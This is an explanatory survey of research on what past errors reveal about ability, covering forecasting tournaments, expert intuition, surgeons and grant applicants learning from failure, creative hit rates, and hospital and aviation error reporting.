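Mellers and her colleagues gave the volunteers intelligence tests, questionnaires and quizzes before the tournament. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports results for 743 people who forecast in both of the first two years. The researchers compared each person's Brier score only with other people's scores on the same question, so that people couldn't look good by choosing easy questions.

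The table shows how several measures correlate with these scores. Lower Brier scores are better, so a negative correlation means that people who were higher on that measure tended to be more accurate.

| Measure | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|
| Intelligence (several tests combined) | −0.22 |
| Knowledge of politics | −0.22 |
| Open-mindedness | −0.10 |
| Training in probability | −0.17 |
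| Working in a team | −0.30 |
| Time spent on a question | −0.30 |
| Number of forecasts per question | −0.49 |

More intelligent people were slightly more accurate. If both measures follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.22 means that someone of above-average intelligence has about a 57% chance of above-average accuracy. The link may be stronger in the general population, because nearly everyone in the tournament was bright. Participants did about as well as MIT students on a short test of tricky reasoning problems.

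The link with intelligence also weakened over time. Scores on a test of visual patterns correlated at −0.22 with Brier scores on the first 50 questions, but only at −0.10 on the last 50. Practice may have helped forecasters with lower test scores catch up, although the group of active forecasters may also have changed.

The questionnaire on open-mindedness asked how willing people were to consider evidence against their own beliefs. Scores correlated only weakly with forecasting accuracy, which gives little support to the popular claim that intellectual humility is the mark of a brilliant mind. People's behavior predicted accuracy better than their descriptions of themselves. The best single predictor was the number of forecasts a person made on each question, which served as the measure of belief updating.

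This seems to only partly support Bezos's remark that people who are right a lot often change their minds, because someone who returns to a question a week before it closes knows more than someone who answered it three months earlier and never looked again. When Mellers and colleagues scored only the first forecast on each question, frequent updaters had no advantage. Their advantage was largest on the last forecast, after returning to the question had made them less wrong.

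The volunteers were also wrong fairly often. On average, their forecasts were on the correct side of 50% on only 75% of the days they had a forecast in place. However, people with better Brier scores tended to be on the wrong side less often. The correlation between the two measures was 0.89, so counting how often people were right would have ranked them in much the same order as the Brier score, at least in this tournament.

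### Frequent small revisions and large reversals

Counting forecasts doesn't distinguish a person who moves from 60% to 65% from one who moves from 90% to 10%. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, in *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), separated them, using over 400,000 forecasts from all four years of the tournament. Their main analysis covers 515 people who worked alone and revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. They measured three things:

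- frequency, the number of different forecasts a person makes on a question, including the first;
- magnitude, the average size of the changes in percentage points;
- confirmation, the share of a person's forecasts that merely re-enter the previous number.

Suppose a forecaster gives Assad a 25% chance of losing power, later enters 25% again, then moves to 45% and finally to 9%. Her frequency is 3, and her magnitude is 28 points, the average of her 20-point and 36-point changes. Her confirmation rate is 25%, because one of her four entries repeated the one before it.

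People who updated their forecasts often were more accurate, and so were people who made small changes. To avoid circular reasoning, the researchers measured people's habits on half of the questions and their accuracy on the other half. The next table splits people at the median for each habit. The medians were 1.6 forecasts per question and a change of 19 percentage points. Scores are on the scale from 0 to 2.

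| Changes | Brier score | Calibration penalty | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, infrequent | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |
| Small, infrequent | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large, frequent | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small, frequent | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |

People who made frequent small changes to their forecasts were almost perfectly calibrated and were also the best at separating likely events from unlikely ones. The tournament's "superforecasters", the top 2% each year, made especially frequent and small changes. After promotion to elite teams, they averaged 5.1 forecasts per question and changes of 11 points, compared with 2.0 forecasts and 20 points in the main sample.

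Updating often and updating in small steps help for different reasons. Frequent updaters were no more accurate than others at first but improved as they took in news. People who made small changes were more accurate from their first forecast, so they had less to correct. A large reversal usually means that at least one of the two forecasts was badly wrong.

A result from probability theory makes this exact. If a forecaster is calibrated and uses all the available information, nobody can predict the direction of her next change. It follows that if her first forecast is *p*, and we square each change she makes, including the final jump to 1 or 0 when the answer is known, then on average

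sum of squared changes = p(1 − p)

If a forecaster starts at 50%, her squared changes should therefore add up to 0.25 on average. Suppose she moves from 50% to 90%, then to 20%, then to 85%, and the event happens. Her squared changes add up to 0.16 + 0.49 + 0.42 + 0.02, or about 1.1, more than four times that average. This can happen on a single eventful question, but if it keeps happening, she is overreacting to the news.

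Atanasov and colleagues applied a test based on this idea and found that forecasts moved too much on average. Only people who made small changes moved their forecasts by about the right amount. In a second test, they recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if all their changes had been larger or smaller. Making the changes 30% smaller worsened Brier scores by up to 4%, while making them 20% to 30% larger improved scores by about 0.3%. By this test, people reacted slightly too little. The tests give different results for the typical forecaster, but the second shows that merely telling people to make smaller changes would not help. Small changes are mostly a sign that the first forecast was good.

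Training led people to make smaller changes to their forecasts, although it didn't tell them to. The project randomly assigned about half of its forecasters to an hour of instruction, which included looking up how often similar events had happened before. The trained forecasters then made changes that were 12% smaller on average, and the researchers attribute 29% of the training's effect on accuracy to this difference. Someone who starts from the historical frequency of coups is less likely to change a forecast sharply because of one alarming headline.

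People who made small changes scored higher on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems such as visual puzzles. Frequent updaters did not score higher, but they knew more about politics, were more open-minded and clicked on more news links. Those who kept re-entering the same number scored lower on fluid intelligence and were slightly less accurate. Changing one's mind often therefore seems to reflect knowledge and effort more than raw ability, while rarely needing to make a large change reflects ability.

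Atanasov and colleagues quote Bezos's remark and conclude that the evidence supports it, with the qualification that accurate forecasters "are not flip-floppers". The project ranked these forecasters only on accuracy, so unlike the consultants in Li's model, they had no reason to hide their changes of mind. Their revisions may therefore be more honest than those of a politician or a chief executive. The finding may also depend on the subject, because most of the questions were about situations that developed gradually. In a clinical trial, where one announcement can settle the matter, a good forecaster may have to make one very large change.

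### A bad record as evidence

Someone choosing between advisers might have their test scores, their track records or both. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) compared the two in a later tournament run by the same agency. In 2018 the forecasters were unpaid volunteers, and in 2019 they were workers recruited online and paid for their time. Both groups took tests of reasoning and political knowledge and answered questions about their thinking style.

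The researchers used early questions to estimate each person's skill, adjusting for their difficulty. They then checked how well different kinds of information predicted accuracy on questions that closed later. Here higher correlations mean better predictions, and the ranges reflect different ways of estimating skill.

| Information used | Volunteers, 2018 | Paid workers, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and questionnaires | 0.22 | 0.21 |
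| Past performance | 0.28–0.41 | 0.48–0.55 |
| Both | 0.30–0.39 | 0.48–0.54 |

The intelligence tests were useful at the beginning, when people had no track record, but added almost nothing once a record existed. Past performance became the better guide after only about 20 questions had closed. Among the volunteers, the useful part of that early record was the number of forecasts a person had made. The accuracy of those forecasts became the best predictor only after about 40 questions.

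Other results support this. In the Good Judgment Project, Mellers and colleagues identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions. The gap between the groups lasted for the rest of the two years and averaged about half a standard deviation. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews more than 40 ways to identify good forecasters. It sorts them into five kinds, roughly in order of strength, with measures of past accuracy first and psychological tests fourth.

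We can turn these correlations into likelihood ratios. Suppose past and later accuracy have a correlation of 0.5, close to the result for the paid workers, and both follow bell curves. Then two-thirds of the people with below-average records will also be below average later, and one-third will be above average. A below-average record therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 as evidence that someone will be above average later. With the lowest correlation in the table, 0.28, the ratio is about 0.7, so a bad record counts against a person in both cases.

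This is the most direct evidence against treating a record of errors as a good sign, or even ignoring it. It applies to records adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, and a list of someone's failed predictions usually isn't adjusted that way. The tournaments also covered only world politics and economics, and the questions were often on topics the forecasters knew little about. Himmelstein and colleagues suspect that past performance would be even more informative in fields people know well, but they have not tested this.

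A third of the people with bad records would still do better than average later. Noticing their own mistakes would help people be in that third, but intelligence helps with this less reliably than one might expect.

### Seeing one's own errors

People tend to think they are less biased than others, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. In two studies published in 2012, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich described well-known reasoning errors to participants, such as judging a decision by how it turned out. Participants then rated how likely they and other people were to make each error. Most thought they were less prone to these errors than others. The blind spot was no smaller in people with higher cognitive ability, and if anything slightly larger.

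When the researchers tested participants on the same kinds of problem, those without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the errors. This suggests that intelligent people were not simply right to think they were less biased. Irene Scopelliti and colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure the blind spot, and reported in 2015 that the blind spot was largely separate from intelligence. They also found that people with a larger blind spot were more likely to ignore advice, which would make it harder for them to discover their mistakes.

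Dan Kahan and colleagues have argued that reasoning ability can even make some errors worse. In an experiment with 1,111 American adults, they showed some participants the results of an invented trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Of the people who used the cream, 75% got better, compared with 84% of those who did not, though the largest number in the table makes the cream look effective. Most participants misjudged whether it worked, but those who were good with numbers did better than the rest.

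Other participants saw the same numbers in a table showing whether crime had risen or fallen in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. Their answers depended partly on their politics. Participants who were good with numbers were about 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer if it favoured their political side than if it went against it. Among those who were less good with numbers, the gap was about 25 points. Kahan and colleagues called this motivated numeracy. On their account, people accept a first impression that suits them, and make the effort to calculate only when it doesn't. People who are good with numbers are more likely to get the right answer when they make that effort, so the gap is wider among them.

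A person who has read a lot of research on gun laws may have good reason to check a surprising result more carefully than an expected one, so the gap doesn't have to come from political loyalty.

More importantly, the effect of numeracy has not replicated well. Connor and colleagues (2020) ran a modified version of the experiment on 746 people in Western Europe, using immigration instead of guns. Politics again influenced the answers, but participants who were good with numbers were not more polarised than the others. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) tested five political issues on a large, representative sample of Americans and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. There is little reason to think that being good with numbers makes people more likely to misread unwelcome evidence, though it may not protect them from doing so.

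## Mistakes and expertise in working careers

High intelligence does not reliably help people see their own errors, so whether they notice them depends a lot on the feedback they get at work. In some jobs, feedback comes within minutes, but in others people can repeat a mistake for a whole career without finding out.

### When experience produces expertise

Daniel Kahneman became known for documenting errors of intuition, and the psychologist Gary Klein for studying firefighters and others whose intuitions are remarkably good. They spent several years looking for the source of their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they conclude that experience makes intuitive judgement trustworthy only if the environment is regular enough to contain cues worth learning and the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback.

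Fire commanders can usually develop expertise because a burning building tends to give some warning before it collapses, and they soon learn whether they read the signs correctly. Experienced nurses in newborn intensive care can recognise a dangerous infection before blood tests come back positive, partly from cues that the medical literature had not described. People who pick individual shares have no such cues to learn, because if public information showed that a share was about to rise, its price would already have risen.

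Even in a regular environment such as poker, the best players lose many hands, and their skill shows only over a long series of bets. An excellent record can also come from no skill at all. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. His predictions kept coming true, so he had no errors to learn from.

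Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, explained that some studies of experts found great skill and others found very little because they had looked at different kinds of work. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts performed well. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts performed poorly despite their experience. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some tasks and bad at others. An auditor, for example, may be skilled at checking unpaid invoices but much less skilled at spotting fraud.

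Experience without feedback can leave people no better calibrated than beginners. Panko (2003), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, contrasts expert bridge players, who analyse each hand and are well calibrated, with blackjack dealers, who have no reason to analyse the hands they deal and are no better calibrated about the game than the public. He also asked 35 students to build a spreadsheet on their own and then estimate the chance that it contained an error. Their average estimate was 18%, but 86% of the spreadsheets had errors. People rarely test the spreadsheets they build, so they can make hundreds of mistakes without learning from them.

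How much people learn from twenty years of errors can depend on whether they find out about them. A weather forecaster has probably found out about most of her mistakes and had the chance to correct whatever caused them. An admissions officer never learns how the applicants he rejected would have done.

### Deliberate practice and its critics

The Swedish psychologist Anders Ericsson thought that becoming an expert takes more than good feedback. Most people who take up tennis or driving improve until they are good enough for their purposes and then stop improving, however long they continue. Ericsson argued that experts keep improving through deliberate practice, in which a teacher chooses exercises slightly too hard for them and they repeat each one with feedback until they get it right. On this account, experts spend much of their training making mistakes.

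His best-known evidence came from a study of violin students at a Berlin music academy, published with Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer in 1993. The students estimated how much they had practised alone since childhood. By age 18, the ten best had practised for an average of 7,410 hours, ten good students for 5,301, and ten training to be music teachers for 3,420.

Critics accept that practice matters but think Ericsson overstated how much. Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald (2014) combined 88 studies and found that deliberate practice accounted for 26% of the variation in performance in games, 21% in music and 18% in sports. In professions such as selling insurance or flying aircraft, it accounted for less than 1%. Ericsson objected that many of these studies counted activities no teacher had designed, which didn't meet his definition of deliberate practice. Macnamara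 and Megha Maitra repeated the violin study in 2019. The weakest group had again practised much less than the others, but the best violinists had practised no more than the good ones.

Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli (2007) found that one chess player needed only about 3,000 hours of practice to reach master level, while another needed more than 23,000. The slower player had presumably lost many more games and misjudged many more positions. When two players are equally strong, a longer history of mistakes therefore suggests less talent for chess.

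### Negative knowledge

A carpenter who splits a board by driving a nail too close to the end will drill a hole first the next time. She has gained negative knowledge, which is knowledge of what does not work and which mistakes to avoid. In his essay *Negative Expertise* (1994), the AI researcher Marvin Minsky argued that much of what experts know is of this kind, and that psychologists overlook it because it has no visible effect.

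Martin Gartmeier and colleagues (2008) applied the idea to professional work in *Negative Knowledge*. They argue that someone who knows the typical mistakes in a job can act with more certainty, waste less effort on approaches that will fail, and reflect better on their work. This is the most plausible explanation of how past mistakes could lead to present skill. However, the paper is mainly theoretical and does not measure how much of any expert's skill comes from knowing these mistakes.

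A mistake becomes negative knowledge only if the person notices it and identifies the right cause. The carpenter might blame the wood, and the physician with the unwashed hands never saw that anything was wrong. People can also learn from others' mistakes, as an apprentice can learn about nails from the carpenter's split board. Ten years of records from 71 heart surgeons adopting a new technique suggest that they learned more from other surgeons' failures than from other surgeons' successes, but more from their own successes than from their own failures.

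If negative knowledge works as Minsky thought, it should make errors of the same kind rarer. We would expect someone who has acquired it to make many errors early in their career and few later. A person who has made errors at the same rate for twenty years, on tasks of the same difficulty, has probably acquired little of it.

### Surgeons and the point at which learning stops

Sunkee Lee of Carnegie Mellon University and Jisoo Park of Clark University looked for this kind of learning in the records of more than 300 Californian heart surgeons who performed coronary bypass operations in 133 hospitals between 2003 and 2018. Lee and Park counted a patient's death as a failure and measured how surgeons' performance changed as their failures accumulated. Davis reports in *Tepper School Study Finds Not All Failures Lead to Learning* that performance improved with the number of failures up to a point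 and then declined.

Lee and Park think that failures have two opposing effects. Each patient's death gives a surgeon another opportunity to learn, but it also causes distress and makes it more tempting to blame the patient's condition or bad luck. The opportunity to learn matters more at first, but the loss of motivation eventually outweighs it. This shift came later for surgeons with elite training, certified expertise or a specialisation in patient care. Lee and Park had expected this, on the theory that surgeons who are confident in their ability to learn will keep trying to learn.

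Surgeons with very poor results may stop operating, or their hospitals may stop them. Those still operating after many failures should then be better than average, which would make the later decline look smaller than it is. The departure of weaker surgeons therefore can't easily explain the decline, although it might explain some of the earlier improvement.

A surgeon's number of failures is also a poor measure of skill, because it depends on how many operations she has performed and how ill her patients were. After the same number of patient deaths, one surgeon may still be improving while another is getting worse. Lee and Park linked that difference to the surgeons' training and specialisation, but they inferred the surgeons' confidence from these credentials rather than measuring it.

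Avgerinos, Gokpinar and Fragkos (2020), in *The effect of failure on performance over time*, found that recent failures harmed heart surgeons' later performance, but less so when they worked with people they knew well. The effect can be immediate in heart surgery, but it may be weaker in jobs where failure is less serious.

### Scientists who narrowly missed a grant

The best-known evidence that failure can improve a career comes from applicants for R01 grants, the main research grants of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Reviewers score each proposal, and the NIH funds most of those that meet a cut-off. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 623 junior scientists who narrowly missed the cut-off between 1990 and 2005 with 561 who narrowly met it. The two groups had similar publication records, experience and institutions when they applied,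 so luck largely decided who got the money. The grants averaged $1.3 million over five years.

Over the next ten years, the scientists in both groups who stayed in the NIH system published about the same number of papers, but other researchers cited the near misses' papers more often. A "hit" in the table is a paper among the most cited 5% in its field and year.

| Papers by scientists who stayed | Near misses | Narrow winners |
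|---|---|---|
| Hits, years 1–5 | 16.1% | 13.3% |
| Average citations, papers from years 1–5 | 32.3 | 27.0 |
| Average citations, papers from years 6–10 | 32.3 | 28.8 |

One objection is that these figures leave out people who gave up. Wang and colleagues estimate that a near miss raised a scientist's chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system by 12.6 percentage points. If the weaker scientists were the ones who left, those who stayed would look better as a group even if they had learned nothing from rejection.

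To test this, the researchers removed narrow winners until the same share of each group remained. They removed those with many papers and few hits, to raise the hit rate of the rest as much as possible. The near misses still did better. Wang and his colleagues concluded that dropout explained at most part of the difference, and that failure itself had probably made the survivors better. They looked at what these scientists might have done differently, such as choosing newer topics, finding better collaborators or moving to another university, but none of these explained the gap.

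This test can fail if near misses apply again only when their research is going well. Suppose 100 near misses and 100 narrow winners do equally good research overall. Fifty winners apply for another grant, regardless of how their research has gone, but only the 40 near misses whose research has gone best do so. After removing the worst ten of the 50 winners, the researchers would be comparing winners typical of roughly the top 80% of their group with the top 40% of near misses. The near misses would appear to do better even though rejection had not affected anyone's work.

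A much larger study suggests that something like this happened. The Research on Research Institute, with a team led by Vincent Traag of Leiden University, analysed more than 100,000 applications to 14 funding programmes in Europe and North America. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (2025) found the same pattern as Wang and his colleagues among near misses who applied again five years later. But when the team included everyone who had narrowly missed or won a grant, whether or not they applied again, the two groups' later papers had similar citation rates. Near misses also had no advantage after ten years at any of the funders.

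One of the paper's reviewers pointed out that a single funder, the Austrian Science Fund, seemed to be responsible for the whole effect. RoRI's summary, *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*, attributes the near misses' apparent advantage to selection, since people whose first application failed are more likely to apply again if their research has gone well in the meantime. The new study makes this selective dropout the most likely explanation, but it doesn't prove that the original result was wrong, because it measured average citations instead of hits and could not use an exact cut-off at most funders.

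Rejection also damages careers. In the Netherlands, Thijs Bol and colleagues (2018) found that scientists who narrowly missed an early grant won half as much research money over the next eight years as those who narrowly won one. This was partly because the scientists who missed out applied less often. The larger study also found that early winners were more likely to receive later grants, mainly because they kept applying rather than because reviewers favoured them.

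Even if the original result is right, it provides little evidence about people who are often wrong. The near-miss applicants had failed once, with proposals about as good as the winning ones, and their later papers became hits about three times as often as the average paper in their field.

### Repeated failures in science, start-ups and terrorism

Some people who fail several times in a row eventually succeed. In *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019) used three large sets of records to look for early differences between these people and those who don't succeed.

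| Field | Attempts | What counted as success | Quality of a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 776,721 NIH grant applications | Funding | Reviewers' score |
| Start-ups | 58,111 companies with venture capital | Stock market listing or high-value sale | Amount invested |
| Terrorism | 170,350 attacks | At least one death | Number of people wounded |

In all three fields, people's last failed attempts before succeeding were better than their first, though only marginally so for start-ups. Luck alone would not produce this improvement. But long runs of failures were more common than even pure luck would predict, and they would be rare if everyone learned steadily from failure. The researchers therefore built a model in which some people learn from failure and others don't.

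In the model, each attempt has many parts, such as the budget and the preliminary data in a grant application, and every part has a quality score between 0 and 1. When people prepare a new attempt, they look back at their last *k* attempts and find the best version of each part. If that version has a score of *x*, they replace it with probability

p = (1 − x)^α

and otherwise use it again. They are therefore less likely to replace a good version than a bad one, and a higher *α* makes them more likely to keep what they have. The score of a replacement is random, so it may be worse than the old one.

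Suppose *α* is 0.5 and the best version of the budget scores 0.9. The chance of replacing it is the square root of 0.1, or about 32%. Someone who looks back at only one attempt loses the good version as soon as he replaces it, while someone who looks back at three loses it only if she replaces it three times in a row, a chance of about 3%.

Yin and colleagues show that the long-run result changes abruptly when *k* passes 1/*α*, which is 2 in this example. Below that threshold, people improve a little at first and then stall. They work as hard as anyone else, but they keep replacing things that were already good. Above the threshold, their attempts keep improving and take less and less time to prepare. Two people with almost the same habits can therefore have very different careers. Looking back slightly further than the threshold produces improvement as fast as remembering every failure.

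The records fit the model well. The researchers compared people and groups that eventually succeeded with those that failed and then did not try again for at least five years. The first attempts of the two sets were similar in quality. Those who later succeeded had typically improved by their second attempt, although the evidence for this was weak in science. The others had not improved. The time between failures also shortened for those who later succeeded but not for the others, and this difference was visible as early as the second failure.

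People who eventually succeeded had failed about as many times in a row as people who gave up. Learning only that someone has failed six times therefore gives a likelihood ratio of about 1, which is no evidence about whether they will eventually succeed. How their attempts changed from one to the next is much more informative.

Dropout is less of a problem here than in the study of near misses, because the people who gave up are the comparison group. But the study can't show that learning caused the difference. A similar first score does not guarantee similar ability, and more able people may have improved faster. Encouraging comments on a rejected application may also lead someone to try again sooner. Still, in these records, failure predicted success only when people responded to it well.

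### Founders who had failed before

Investors in Silicon Valley sometimes say they like founders who have failed. Paul Gompers, Anna Kovner, Josh Lerner and David Scharfstein (2010) tested whether such founders do better in *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship*. They used records of American companies that had received venture capital, and counted a company as successful if it went public or filed to do so. Founders who had already succeeded had about a 30% chance of succeeding with their next company. Founders who had failed had about a 20% chance, which was within two percentage points of the chance for people who had never founded a venture-backed company.

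Founders who failed therefore seem to have learned very little that helped with their next company, or else what they learned only made up for lower ability. Everyone in the data had persuaded investors to back the new company, and investors presumably turned down many of the least promising founders who had failed before. This selection should have made failed founders look better than they were, yet they barely did better than beginners.

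Success may also come partly from earlier success. Gompers and his colleagues found that 52% of the computer companies founded in 1983 went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. Founders who had succeeded by entering an industry in a good year were especially likely to pick a good industry and year again, which suggests some skill in timing. But customers, suppliers and investors are also more willing to deal with someone who has already succeeded, which would help even a founder who had only been lucky.

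These averages don't separate founders who responded well to failure from those who didn't. Yin and his colleagues' results suggest that both kinds exist, so some founders may have learned a lot even if the average is close to that of beginners. An investor who wants to find them has to look at what they changed after failing. J. P. Eggers and Lin Song (2015) studied one common change, moving to a different industry for the next company. Founders were more likely to switch after a failure than after a success, and those who switched tended to do worse. A founder who blames the industry for a failure may give up knowledge that would have been useful the second time.

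### The cost of changing field

Scientists are also less likely to write a highly cited paper when they move away from what they know. In *The pivot penalty in research*, Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues (2025) examined almost 26 million scientific papers. They scored each paper's "pivot" from 0, if it cited exactly the same journals as its authors had cited before, to 1, if it cited none of them. About 7% of the papers with the smallest pivots became hits, again meaning the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with only about 2% of those with the largest pivots. The researchers found a similar penalty in patents, and it has grown over the past five decades.

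Scientists who change field might be less able than those who stay, or might be leaving because their work was going badly. Hill and his colleagues therefore studied scientists whom events had pushed or pulled into new areas. Some had built on other researchers' papers that journals later retracted, which gave them a reason to change topic that was unrelated to their own ability. Others moved into research on COVID-19 in 2020. In both groups, larger moves led to work with less impact. The drop therefore doesn't seem to be mainly due to less able scientists changing field. More likely, scientists who move can no longer use much of what they have learned.

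Frequent failure in a new field is weak evidence of low ability, because the same person would probably have done better in the old one. It isn't evidence of high ability either, unless more able people are more likely to move. The penalty for changing fields also complicates the idea that changing course is a good response to error. A chemist who gives up a theory that has failed a test can still use most of what she knows about chemistry, but most of that knowledge would be of little use if she left the field.

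### The equal-odds rule

The creative people with the most successes also tend to have the most failures. Kaufman and Gregoire report in *Why Creativity Is a Numbers Game* that Thomas Edison obtained 1,093 patents, most of which led nowhere, and that the patent office rejected about a third of his applications. Shakespeare's plays were also uneven. The psychologist Dean Simonton calculated a popularity score for each play. *Hamlet* scored 100%, *Troilus and Cressida*, written soon afterwards, scored 23%, and *Timon of Athens* scored 3%.

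Simonton explains this with the equal-odds rule. It states that each work a person produces has about the same chance of success, however many they produce. If *T* is the number of works and *ρ* is the average hit rate, then

number of hits = ρT + a random deviation

With a hit rate of 10%, a scientist who publishes 200 papers can expect 20 hits and 180 failures, while one who publishes 20 can expect 2 hits and 18 failures. The first has ten times as many failures but is also far more likely to be famous. The failure rate is what matters for judging them, and it is 90% for both.

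Simonton (2012), in *Assessing Scientific Creativity*, explains why even great scientists can't avoid the failures. He defines the creativity of an idea as

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

where *p* is the probability that the scientist would think of it straight away, *u* is its usefulness, and *v* is how much the scientist knows about its usefulness in advance. All three run from 0 to 1. If a chemist already knows that an idea will work, *v* is 1 and the idea isn't creative at all, because it is obvious. The most creative ideas are those whose value nobody can know beforehand, so scientists have to try them, and many turn out to be useless. When James Watson was working out the structure of DNA, he tried four ways of pairing its bases. Only one of them worked, and it was not the one he preferred.

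Simonton adds that an idea of unknown value can just as well be worthless. Willingness to try such ideas is necessary for creativity but not sufficient, so a long list of failed ideas doesn't distinguish a creative scientist from one who has many bad ideas.

The rule in its usual form also allows hit rates to differ between people, as long as those who produce more don't have systematically higher or lower ones, though it is easy to misread as a claim that everyone has the same rate. *Strict Equal Odds* (Forthmann, Szardenings and colleagues, 2020) derives a test for that stronger claim. If many scientists each publish 50 papers and all have a hit rate of 10%, they will average 5 hits, and by chance about three-quarters of them will have between 3 and 7. If many instead have no hits or 15, their hit rates must differ. If the numbers vary less than chance would produce, even the usual form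 of the rule is wrong.

Other research shows that hit rates do differ between scientists. Roberta Sinatra and colleagues (2016) studied the careers of thousands of scientists and found that some consistently get more citations per paper than others. They modeled a paper's impact as the product of luck, which varies from paper to paper, and a number they called *Q*, which stays about the same throughout a scientist's career. Ulf Sandström and Peter van den Besselaar (2016) examined about 48,000 researchers in Sweden and found that the share of highly cited papers did not fall as people published more, and in some fields it rose.

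Hit rates probably look more equal than they are because people who rarely succeed drop out of the data. Scientists whose papers nobody cites often lose their funding or leave research, and studies of famous composers or inventors leave out people who produced hundreds of works without a single success. We therefore can't estimate how often people who fail many times become great from a list of great creators who had many failures.

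Sinatra and her colleagues also found that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Scientists tend to have their biggest successes when they publish the most, not after they have accumulated enough failures. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that failures steadily improve a scientist's judgement about which projects will matter. Reviewers may give a fourth grant application a better score than the first, as Yin and his colleagues found, because the applicant has learned how to write one. It is much harder to learn to judge whether research will be important, because its importance can take ten years to become clear and depends on what everyone else discovers in the meantime.

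The number of failures mainly measures how much someone has attempted. Suppose two inventors each hold ten valuable patents, but one needed 50 attempts and the other needed 200. The second has almost five times as many failures and has probably worked harder, but the first inventor's next patent is more likely to be valuable.

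## How organisations catch and learn from errors

The number of errors a hospital records can depend mostly on how willing its staff are to admit them. Amy Edmondson, who now teaches at Harvard Business School, discovered this in the 1990s while testing the idea that well-led teams make fewer mistakes.

### Drug errors in eight hospital units

Edmondson's 1996 paper, summarised in Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, compares eight units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, medical investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential written reports from staff. They counted errors that had harmed a patient or could have. Edmondson separately asked the nurses, doctors and pharmacists how well their units worked, and 159 of the 289 replied.

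The units had between 2.3 and 23.7 recorded errors per 1,000 patient days. Edmondson expected the best-run units to have the lowest rates, but rates were higher in units whose staff thought better of their nurse manager, their colleagues and their unit's performance, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.76. Adjusting for how ill the patients were made the pattern slightly stronger, so the higher rates in the better units weren't simply due to sicker patients.

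She concluded that staff in these units were more willing to report errors. The pattern was strongest for errors that would have stayed hidden unless someone reported them, which is what we would expect if she was right. The table shows how staff ratings of the nurse manager correlated with different groups of errors.

| Rating of the nurse manager | All recorded errors | Known only from voluntary reports | Also found in patients' charts |
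|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Setting direction | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.41 |

Staff have little reason to hide harmful drug reactions that involve no human error, and these were unrelated to the ratings. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, watched the units at work and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, with one exception. According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), managers in the open units often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes, while those in the punitive units tended to wear business suits. One nurse in a punitive unit who had made an error said, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad."

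With only eight units, the differences between the columns of the table could be due to chance. Two survey measures of willingness to report were also only weakly related to the error rates (0.55 and 0.44, neither significant). And as Edmondson stressed, the study can't show how many errors each unit really made, because

recorded errors = errors made × share that come to light

If a hospital unit makes 10 errors per 1,000 patient days and records 80% of them, its record shows 8. If another unit makes 20 and records only 20%, its record shows 4, so it looks twice as safe despite making twice as many errors. Similarly, if two doctors make the same number of mistakes, the more honest one will have the worse record. A long list of admitted errors may therefore be a sign of openness rather than skill.

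Some hospitals count errors in ways that don't depend on anyone's honesty. Even expert readers of mammograms make errors 10% to 15% of the time, so a few missed tumours are little guide to a doctor's ability. When Kim Adcock became head of radiology at Kaiser Permanente in Colorado, he used years of patient records to work out each doctor's error rate. The doctors could then see whether their rates were within the normal range and review the X-rays they had misread to find out why.

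Organisations don't always learn from the problems their staff notice. Edmondson and Anita Tucker studied nine hospitals with a reputation for excellent nursing, where Tucker observed 26 nurses. Each nurse ran into a problem about once an hour, usually missing supplies or information rather than a mistake of her own. In 93% of cases the nurse found a quick fix, such as taking supplies from the next unit, and carried on. Nurses told someone who might have been able to remove the cause in only 7% of cases.

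### Confidential reporting in aviation

American pilots have an obvious reason to hide their mistakes from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine them or suspend their licences. In 1975 the FAA therefore arranged for the space agency NASA to collect reports of mistakes and hazards through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how it works:

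1. A pilot, mechanic, flight attendant or anyone else sends NASA a description of what happened. The form includes a strip with the sender's name and contact details.
2. NASA staff check whether the report describes an accident or a crime. If it does, they pass it to the authorities with the name attached. (NASA asks people not to send it such reports.)
3. For other reports, they can contact the sender with questions. They then stamp the strip with the date and return it as proof that the person reported, without keeping a copy.
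4. They delete everything else that could identify the sender or anyone named in the report.
5. They warn the FAA about urgent hazards and publish what they learn from the reports, so that the FAA can correct the problems.

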